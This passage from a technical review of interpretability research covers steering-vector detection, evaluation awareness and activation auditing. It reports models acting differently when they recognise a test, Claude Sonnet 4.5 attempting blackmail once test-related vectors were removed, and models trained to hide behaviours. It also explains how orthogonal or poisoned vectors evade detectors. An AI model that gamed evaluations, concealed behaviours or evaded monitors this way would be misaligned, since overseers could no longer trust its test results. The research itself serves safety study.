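The prompt then asked something like "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" Half of the detection training examples contained a plain concept injection, and the model learned to answer that it detected a thought about that concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, so that the model could not just repeat a concept named in the prompt. The last quarter was split evenly between injections of random vectors and runs with no injection, and the model learned to answer that it detected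 nothing in either case.

The researchers mixed these 6,828 examples with an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities. Training an adapter on the combined data took about four hours per model on one graphics processor.

The models were trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others, including abstract nouns, chess notation and words in 13 languages. The values in the last column of the table come from the formula in the previous section, again with half of all trials assumed to contain an injection.

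| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the right concept | Chance of an injection after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 13% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33% |
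| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 36% |

Before training, when Qwen2.5-32B answered "no", there was still a 48% chance that a vector had been injected, so its denials were almost worthless. Training made them useful, at least for vectors of this type.

The exact detection and false-alarm rates are uncertain. No model gave a false alarm in the clean trials, but with 125 such trials the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. When the researchers varied the token position in Gemma, false alarms rose to 4–6%. Llama 3 8B detected 43% of injections in the main test and 88% in a comparison of layers, although the injections were at about the same depth.

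The text also still affects the trained models' answers. Gemma named the injected concept correctly 89% of the time when the prompt included a false claim that a different concept had been injected. This fell to 70% when the context included a statement that the conversation was about something else, because Gemma more often answered that there was no injection.

### Vectors that escape the detector

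Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a standard statistical model to explain why detection should be learnable. Suppose that activations h vary around an average μ, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much they vary in each direction. If someone may have added a known vector v, the best test computes

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and answers "steered" if s passes a threshold. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Adding v at strength α raises s in proportion to α, so detection should rise steeply once the shift stands out from normal variation. In Gemma, it went from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

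If the detector has learned v but someone injects a different vector u of the same length, the score rises by α vᵀΣ⁻¹u. If activations varied equally in every direction, the increase would be proportional to the cosine similarity between u and v. The researchers tested this prediction by computing vectors in other ways and scaling them all to the same length. The table shows some results, with each vector's cosine similarity to the type used in training.

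| How the vector was computed | Cosine similarity | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, as in training | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.937 | 96% |
| Weights of a logistic-regression probe | 0.856 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge-regression probe | 0.699 | 64% |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 0.287 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

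Across all the methods, the correlation between similarity and detection is above 0.9. However, the methods form two clusters, with no similarity values between 0.29 and 0.70, so it is unclear how similar a vector has to be before the model detects it.

In the simple model, a vector with a similarity of 0.287 needs about 3.5 times the usual strength to produce the same score. A random direction in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers typically has a similarity of about 1/64 to any given vector, so it would need about 64 times the strength, and the text would become incoherent long before that. A vector with zero similarity could not produce that score at any strength. The 500 training vectors span at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,596 dimensions orthogonal to all of them.

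The models learned to answer "no" to random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal to the concept vectors. A denial under an unfamiliar vector is therefore close to the behavior they were trained to produce, and does not mean that the activations were unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the models learned to detect particular directions rather than anomalies in general, but they had also trained the models to ignore one kind of anomaly.

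An undetected vector matters only if it still steers the model, and the comparison does not show whether the PCA vectors did. In the risk-taking experiments, the vectors that changed how models gambled were nearly at right angles to the ones built from descriptions of people, which suggests that effective vectors can be very different from descriptive ones. Ferrara's trained pain reporter also rarely named states it had not been trained on.

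A different training task gave similar results. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. The variety of the training injections evidently matters a lot, since the same model reached only 14.9% when trained on random noise instead of concepts, and 28.2% when all the training injections were at the same layer.

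They also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 100% at the best layer and strength, so the skill transfers only under some conditions.

### Many vectors, one detection direction

To find out how a trained model turns so many different vectors into the same answer, Fonseca Rivera and Africa followed the injections through Gemma 2 9B. At each layer ℓ, they measured the change that concept c caused:

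Δ_c(ℓ) = h_steered(ℓ) − h_clean(ℓ)

They averaged these changes over the training concepts at the last layer to get a "detection direction". For 18 held-out concepts, the cosine similarity between the change and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. The later layers seem to rotate different vectors towards a shared direction, which the output step then turns into words. For "anger", the rotated change strongly raised the score for "Yes" and lowered the score for "No".

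A single linear formula, Δ_c(41) ≈ A v_c + b, predicted the change at the last layer with a similarity of 0.85 on concepts not used to fit it. Only rescaling the injected vector gave a similarity of 0.44, which supports the idea that the layers in between rotate the vector. The researchers then skipped those layers and added the predicted change directly at the last layer. The probability of detection was 0.503, almost the same as with a normal injection (0.502). When they added the original vector at the last layer instead, the probability was 0.326, slightly lower than without any injection.

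No small group of attention heads appears to be responsible for detection. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. By contrast, Zou and colleagues identified 32 heads that influenced reports, but they used a different task and models that had not been trained to detect steering.

Gemma already transformed injected vectors in a similarly predictable way before training, but adding the change predicted from the untrained model did not trigger a report in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirects an existing process instead of building a new one. Because that process ends in a higher score for "Yes", it would be worth asking the trained model unrelated questions during an injection. The same check exposed the bias in Llama-3.1-8B.

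### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether detection training helps models resist steering, using 150 factual questions from the PopQA benchmark and vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. Averaged over six steering strengths, all five models gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training. The increase was smallest in Qwen2.5-7B, at 4 percentage points, and largest in Gemma, where the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

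Part of this increase may come from how answers were counted. Strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, which does not count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent before training. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. They were more steerable in that sense, but the original models had become incoherent more than they had resisted the vector.

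The other test used 100 harmful requests and a vector that promotes compliance. Without steering, the original Qwen2.5-32B complied with 1% of the requests and the trained version with 23%. With the strongest steering, the rates rose to 19% and 55%. Most of this 36-point gap (22 points) existed before steering, but the vector also increased compliance more in the trained model (32 points compared with 18). The researchers attribute the loss of safety behaviour to fine-tuning in general. Other studies have found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. A control model trained only on the ordinary instructions would show how much of the loss comes from learning to detect steering.

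General abilities also declined, most of all in Gemma. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the adapter down to 70% of its strength raised the mathematics score to 66.5% but cut detection from 95% to 77%. Such losses may be avoidable, since Hahami and colleagues found only small ones in their Llama models.

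Neither test of resistance used models trained to answer correctly despite the vector. The researchers suggest that the detection signal leads to a verbal report but does not feed back into the computation in a way that cancels the vector. Training the models explicitly to resist the vector might change that.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a similar gap between noticing and correcting. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics, and in 3.8% of its answers it interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Most of the noticing seems to come from reading its own text. When they gave an unsteered copy the same off-topic beginnings, it corrected itself more often and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts, compared with about 50% under steering. Fine-tuning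 Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it interrupt itself more often but did not raise its success rate. (That training did not include active steering either.)

### Training models to report hidden behaviours

Fine-tuning can also give a model a lasting tendency that it does not disclose, and similar training can make it describe that tendency. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter to make each copy describe its own. They tested the adapter on models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to confess them. It gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but it also often reported behaviours that they did not have. In a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward system, it revealed 16 of 52 specific behaviours but never the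 overall aim behind them.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model under audit. They run the model on its own fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts, and take the difference between the average activations as a behaviour direction. The adapter then learns to keep this direction active while the model completes sentences about what is unusual in its replies. An extra training term stops the model from acting out the behaviour, for example by answering in French instead of saying that it answers in French.

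On Qwen3-14B, with seven hidden behaviours and one harmless control, this method produced a correct description in at least one of five answers for 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the single shared adapter. False claims about other behaviours fell from 59% to 29% of all answers, which still leaves an auditor many to sort through.

The descriptions seem to depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the procedure at several points while a model was learning to switch to French after a secret code. Correct reports stayed at or below 8% until the model had largely acquired the habit, then exceeded 50%. Replacing the behaviour direction with a random one produced no correct reports. However, the trained models described their behaviour without identifying its trigger, and they often invented one.

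This approach can uncover a behaviour that an auditor cannot yet describe, but the auditor needs the fine-tuning data to find the direction. Someone who secretly adds a vector while the model runs leaves no such data. The method also starts from sentences that assume something unusual is present, so it is better suited to describing a suspected change than to detecting one.

### Exposing tampering or recognising a test

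A model that reports steering could warn people about interference they cannot see. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes one example, a poisoned vector that has its advertised effect, such as making a model answer in Spanish, but also makes it comply with harmful requests. A person who installs the vector already knows that the model is being steered, so a report would help only if it identified the hidden effect.

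The same paper tests a defence that does not depend on self-reports. Removing the direction associated with refusal from the poisoned vectors undid 82% of their harmful effect on average and left the advertised effect nearly intact. But an attacker who knows about the defence can build a vector that barely overlaps with that direction. A model trained to detect familiar directions has the same weakness, especially if the attacker can test vectors on a copy of it.

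The ability to detect steering could also undermine safety evaluations in which testers steer a model, for instance to make it less aware that it is being tested. A model that notices the steering vector might conclude that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Fonseca Rivera and Africa therefore argue against assuming that models cannot detect steering.

The researchers tested whether the trained models used detection to resist steering and found no resistance. They did not test whether the models used it to recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. The lack of resistance is only mildly reassuring, because a model that notices a vector could behave more cautiously even if it cannot cancel the vector's effect.

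For now, testers can largely avoid the conflict because the detector is a separate adapter, which they could attach to look for tampering and leave off during evaluations. This would no longer work if ordinary training gave models the same ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that preference training already produces a weaker form of that ability without any examples of steering.

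## Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

Safety testers also use steering. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the result a poor guide to its behaviour after release. Testers therefore look for a direction that represents this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, and steer against it. This may stop the model from writing sentences such as "this is a test" without stopping it from recognising the test and acting accordingly. Someone who reads only the text would then trust the result too much.

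### Why testers suppress evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Such statements are easy to count, and developers publish the counts, but these omit cases where the model believes it is being tested and doesn't say so.

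The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured stated and unstated awareness of testing in two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite these figures to show that models can mention testing less often without becoming less aware of it. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may suggest to the model that it was being tested.

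Testers can also try to make their tests more realistic. The J-lens paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes a simple measure of test awareness, based on how strongly an activation favours the words "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 test suites to read like real requests, Opus 4.6's score fell on all 11, significantly so on eight. The rewriting reduced the model's recognition of tests but did not eliminate it. Steering is attractive because it does not require changing the prompts.

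In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from real ones. The probes correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests, so the model probably already represents these evaluations as artificial. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered several reasoning models' awareness of being tested. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models, so suppressing awareness does not always reveal worse behaviour.

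### How to build an evaluation-awareness direction

A widely reused direction comes from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda, ICLR 2026). Hua and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one begins with something like "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction is the mean activation at the last token of the real-user prompts minus the mean at the last token of the evaluator prompts. Adding it pushes the model towards treating the conversation as deployment (ordinary use), and subtracting it pushes the model towards treating the conversation as an evaluation.

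Heidari and colleagues rebuilt this direction in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used it to separate everyday chats from questions in MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty. Every model reached an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer, although some layers did worse than chance. The chats and the benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate the direction, since the 16 pairs hold them constant. Holding them constant reduces their influence on the direction, but it can still respond to topic, style or length in texts outside those pairs.

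In the two Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the direction already separated the two kinds of prompt after pretraining, before the models learned to act as assistants. Supervised fine-tuning then changed the direction considerably (its cosine similarity with the earlier version was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger). Later training barely changed it, with similarities of 0.998 or more.

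Researchers can choose other contrasts, such as a test against an ordinary conversation, or fiction against reality. These are different beliefs, since a real user might ask an exam question and an evaluator might present a true story. A vector that suppresses one of these beliefs may leave the others in place.

### The type-hint model organism

To find out whether steering changes more than the model's words, Hua and colleagues trained a model organism, based on Llama Nemotron 49B, to write type hints in Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional labels that state what kind of value a variable should hold. Writing them was a useful behaviour to measure because it depended on the model's view of its situation but did not involve talking about tests.

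The training used synthetic documents that described a model with this habit. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* explains that the model also learned to avoid emojis with evaluators, and to treat any conversation with a fictional evaluation company called Wood Labs as a test, regardless of other clues. The experimenters can therefore use the company's name as a cue that they add or remove.

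Steering towards deployment reduced the model's use of type hints during evaluations. A vector that only made the word "test" less likely would not obviously have this effect, so the drop in type hints is better evidence of a changed belief than a drop in mentions of testing.

Losing the type hints under steering does not show that Nemotron failed to recognise the test when it read the prompt, because the model writes out its reasoning before its code. If the reasoning includes "this is an evaluation, so I should add type hints", the later code may depend on that sentence. A vector that only prevented the sentence could then remove the type hints too. To separate these two effects, researchers need to remove the sentence without steering.

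### Silence without steering

Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled parts of the Nemotron organism's reasoning until their checks found no mention of a test (*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, ICML workshop, 2026). The model wrote the replacement text in its own words, and they added no vector. It still wrote type hints 7 percentage points more often in evaluation prompts than in matched deployment prompts. In a smaller organism based on Qwen3.5, the gap after the same treatment was 65.3 points.

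A tester who counted mentions of being tested would have recorded no awareness in either model. The internal distinction between evaluation and deployment also remained. Probes trained on prompts unrelated to coding could still detect it in the resampled text, with an AUC of 0.81 for Nemotron's responses and 0.71 for Qwen's.

These models may have learned a direct link between certain prompts and type hints, with no belief in between, since the experimenters trained the link on purpose. The distinction matters less to a tester, who has the same problem whether the model behaves differently in tests because of a belief or a direct link.

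*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual direction, again in a model organism, into a part that represents the situation and a part that represents the choice of action. Steering with a situation vector made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional rise in mentions of testing. But combining steering with the removal of these mentions showed that mentioning the test strengthens the change in behaviour.

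A model can therefore show test-specific behaviour without writing that it is being tested, yet writing so can still amplify the behaviour. If steering halves the behaviour, it is hard to tell whether it weakened the model's recognition of the test or only removed the sentences that amplified the effect. How much those sentences matter probably varies between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that adding or deleting them has at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

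### Removing test-related vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers trained the type-hint organisms to behave differently in tests. Anthropic tried a similar intervention on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training, using the blackmail scenario from the emotion-steering experiments.

The J-lens had shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the model's activations early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 such words and word fragments, including "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation", "mock" and "evalu". They removed the matching J-lens vectors from the residual stream at every token position, throughout the workspace layers. With these vectors removed, they ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

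| | Unaltered | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 7% rate would be about 4 to 12%. The unaltered model made no attempts in 180 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the runs used only six prompts, so the rate in a new version of the scenario could easily fall outside the 4 to 12% interval.

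The model still declined in the large majority of the altered runs. It gave ethical reasons, for instance that blackmail is "wrong regardless of my situation". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test contributed to the model's good behaviour in this scenario but was not the only cause.

The fall from 71% to 3% is less informative than the 13 blackmail attempts. J-lens vectors promote particular words, so removing 28 vectors for words related to testing should reduce talk about testing. (The list includes "testing" but not "test", the word the model used, though their vectors are presumably similar.) None of the 28 vectors concerns blackmail, so the attempts are better evidence that the removal changed how the model understood its situation, and in the altered transcripts it treated the shutdown as real.

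Removing vectors at every position might also have damaged the model's judgement in some other way. Removing 28 unrelated but equally active J-lens vectors would test this, but the paper describes no such control for the blackmail scenario. "Fake" and "fictional" also concern whether the emails are genuine, which matters even if nobody is testing the model. People would also take a threat less seriously if they believed it was fictional.

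Another result in the paper suggests that the model's awareness of being tested draws on this broader suspicion. A sparse autoencoder feature that responds to hoaxes and April Fools' science papers was also active on the blackmail prompt. Suppressing this feature alone reduced the number of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test from 28 of 50 to 10.

### Steering changes how often models mention a test

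Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's position along the direction was at most weakly correlated with how much awareness of being tested the model's response showed, which suggests that stated awareness does not simply express what the direction represents. They used 1,000 MASK prompts, and a second language model rated each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between position and rating never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models even the best layer did no better than a random direction.

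Few responses were rated above 0, so the ratings vary little, which limits what the weak correlation can show. Steering is a more direct test. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models, one layer at a time, at doses of up to 1. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by as much as 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty responses.

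Steering towards deployment did not consistently lower the rating. The researchers expected this, since the ratings were already close to zero. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the case testers care about, in which a model often mentions tests and they want it to stop.

Even the increase has two possible explanations. The vector may have made the models believe they were being tested, or it may only have made them more likely to mention evaluators, since half of the prompts used to build it mention one. The study rated only what the models wrote, so it does not show which explanation is right.

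### A marker that replaces the words

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism for this purpose in November 2026. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After this training, the model reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to use the sign. The researchers then used another model to remove these passages from the reasoning, left the sign in the answers, and trained the model organism on the edited text.

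The sign labels each prompt without relying on whether the model talks about tests. The model mostly stopped talking about them, but on the exam-style benchmarks it still mentioned that it was answering a test question in up to 20% of responses.

The next table shows how often the sign appeared under different system prompts and under steering. All the system prompts identified the model as an X100, and some added a statement about its situation. The steering vector came from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs. The researchers added it at six layers, with a dose of 0.10 per layer towards evaluation and 0.12 per layer towards deployment.

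| Benchmark | No statement | Told "evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
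| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

A sentence in the system prompt usually had a much larger effect than the vector. We can compare the two by calculating how much of the drop caused by "not an evaluation" steering also achieved:

share = (rate with no statement − steered rate) / (rate with no statement − rate when told "not an evaluation")

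For WildChat, this gives (14.8 − 0.9) / (14.8 − 0.2), or 95%. For BBH it is 41%, for TruthfulQA 21% and for MMLU 9%. The vector therefore removed nearly all of the sign on WildChat, where the model rarely used it, but mostly failed to remove it where the evidence of a test was strongest.

One reason may be that the vector contrasts two kinds of people the model could be talking to, while the sign seems to depend on the kind of question. Across 3,176 prompts, the organism used the sign more often on prompts where the original Qwen model's output stated that it was answering a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42). It used the sign slightly less often where that output stated that the request seemed intended as an evaluation (−0.09). Telling the model that it was in deployment barely helped on the exam questions either, possibly because a multiple-choice question is still a test question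 when a real user asks it.

The strong effect of the prompts also may not mean that they changed what the model organism believed. It had learned a rule about how to act in evaluations, so when a system prompt stated whether it was being evaluated, it could have followed the statement without believing it.

The researchers also tried to predict the sign from activations before the model began reasoning. Their methods used only the original Qwen model, so they could not have learned what the sign means. Across four benchmarks, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best linear probe and 0.72 for the best J-lens readout. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because on BBH the first word of the prompt predicts the sign almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.97). The vector used for steering had a median AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, so a direction can change a behaviour without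 predicting when it will occur.

### Has steering removed the belief or only the remark?

Steering may produce many of these results without changing the model's belief that it is being tested. Models learn in training to make some remarks and avoid others, and a direction that changes how often a model mentions tests may represent only that tendency. If so, steering against it would make the model less likely to mention the test but leave it aware of the test, and the tester would lose a useful warning sign.

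The evidence supports part of this objection. In the type-hint organisms, test-specific behaviour continued after remarks about testing were no longer detected, so silence alone does not show that a model has stopped believing it is being tested. But steering reduced type hints in Hua and colleagues' model, and removing test-related vectors from Sonnet 4.5 led to blackmail that the unaltered model never attempted. Interventions that changed only what the models say about tests would not necessarily have had these effects.

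Steering may also change behaviour directly, rather than by changing the model's belief that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine ways to build an awareness vector for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, including four copied from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Of those four, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. If a vector directly makes a model more harmful, harmful behaviour under steering is not evidence of what the model was hiding. Another vector, built from prompts that nudge the model to consider whether it is in an evaluation, could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm at every strength.

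Awareness may not be a single quantity either. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between thoughts in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions and thoughts that the user is testing its boundaries. Under every steering condition in the study, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of thought than after the second. A vector that suppresses one kind more than the other could therefore change the compliance rate even if the model remained equally sure that it was being tested.

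Several checks would help to distinguish a changed belief from a changed habit of speech or a general shift in behaviour.

- *Steer in both settings.* A vector that works by changing the belief should make behaviour in tests resemble behaviour in deployment, and should have little effect on conversations the model already treats as real. If harmful behaviour rises equally in both, the vector is probably making the model more harmful.
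- *Measure a harmless behaviour with no link to talk about tests*, such as type hints. Researchers have to train this into a model, and a vector that works on the trained copy may not work on the original.
- *Steer only while the model reads the prompt.* This would show whether the vector changes how the model understands the situation, or acts later on the sentences it writes.
- *Compare steering with realistic prompts.* If steering and rewriting the scenario both make the model believe that the situation is real, they should change its behaviour in similar ways.
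- *Remove unrelated vectors* with an equally large effect on the model's predictions, to measure how much bad behaviour comes from damage alone.

Internal readings can add to these checks, but they are not fully independent of the steering. Gurnee and colleagues report that steering Opus 4.6 along a direction that contrasts tests with ordinary conversations changed the J-lens score for "fictional" and "simulation" as expected on all six test suites. The steering therefore affected more than the model's final choice of words. But the steering vector may contain some of the "fictional" and "simulation" directions, in which case adding or subtracting it would change the score even if the model's view of its situation stayed the same.

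Evaluation-awareness vectors are also computed with the same difference-of-means method as the vectors that Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detectors recognised best. A model trained as those detectors were might therefore take the steering itself as a sign that it is being tested.

### The newest models

Anthropic has used this kind of steering in its own assessments. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring unstated evaluation awareness and on inhibiting the model's internal representations of it. The issue has since become more pressing because a newer Anthropic model seems to act on its awareness of being tested more often than its predecessors. Anthropic released that model on November 9, 2026, as Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable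 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For the new system card, an automated investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests, and a judge rated the evidence that the model was aware of being tested from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more requires internal readings that connect this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

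These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the card by the LessWrong user cheema (2026). cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. The model may well have recognised more than 43% of the tests, because a transcript in which it recognises the test without acting on it gets a rating of 5 or less.

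The complaint seems fair, because the rating cannot replace an intervention. A judge who sees "test" in the readings just before a refusal may conclude that awareness of the test caused the refusal, but the model might have refused anyway, as Sonnet 4.5 did in most runs after researchers removed the vectors. Rerunning the same tests with the awareness direction suppressed, and with the controls above, would give an estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior. Anthropic encourages Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude did so, awareness would distort test results much less, but a rating that counts choices influenced by awareness suggests that it doesn't always.

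AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) explains that developers often have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

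Testers also depend on the written reasoning when they estimate the effect of awareness by comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the two groups of runs probably differ in other ways. To learn how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, testers have to change the prompt, the written reasoning or the activations.

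## Reading unreported influences from the activations

Before testers change a model's activations, they can try to read them. A linear probe does this with little compute, as Ferrara's probes did for the pain vector, but testers must first decide what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. Testers who don't know what is influencing a model need a tool that can reveal influences they haven't thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained copies of Claude to translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and again for Opus 4.8.

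### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise

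L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns from this error directly, as in ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and earns more reward the closer R(z) comes to h. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

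This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore trained both parts first on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. So the descriptions start out as one model's guesses about another, and some of those guesses may survive later training. The two parts don't seem to have developed a secret code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

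### Tracing the replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such transcript, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly described the user as really being a native Russian speaker, even before the first plausible cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

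This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They then found such data. The case is good evidence for the method because the descriptions led to a prediction that the researchers could check outside the model. It also seems unlikely that anyone would have thought to train a probe for this.

### Awareness of testing that the model did not mention

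To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and obtained a description for each token. A second model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and one positive description was enough to flag the transcript.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary, reports that the measure flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test there. It flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it was in a test.

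These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description has an independent probability p of being positive, the share of flagged transcripts is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

so a rate of 26% corresponds to only about 0.6% of descriptions. By the same formula, a judge that was wrong about 1% of descriptions would flag about 40% of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations is therefore better evidence of the judge's accuracy than its 97% agreement with two of the researchers on 186 descriptions. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, both of which turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

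Some of the positive descriptions mention only that a text looks like a SWE-bench task or an exam question. A model can recognise a benchmark's format without believing that anyone is testing it. This distinction also mattered for Donnelly and colleagues' model organism.
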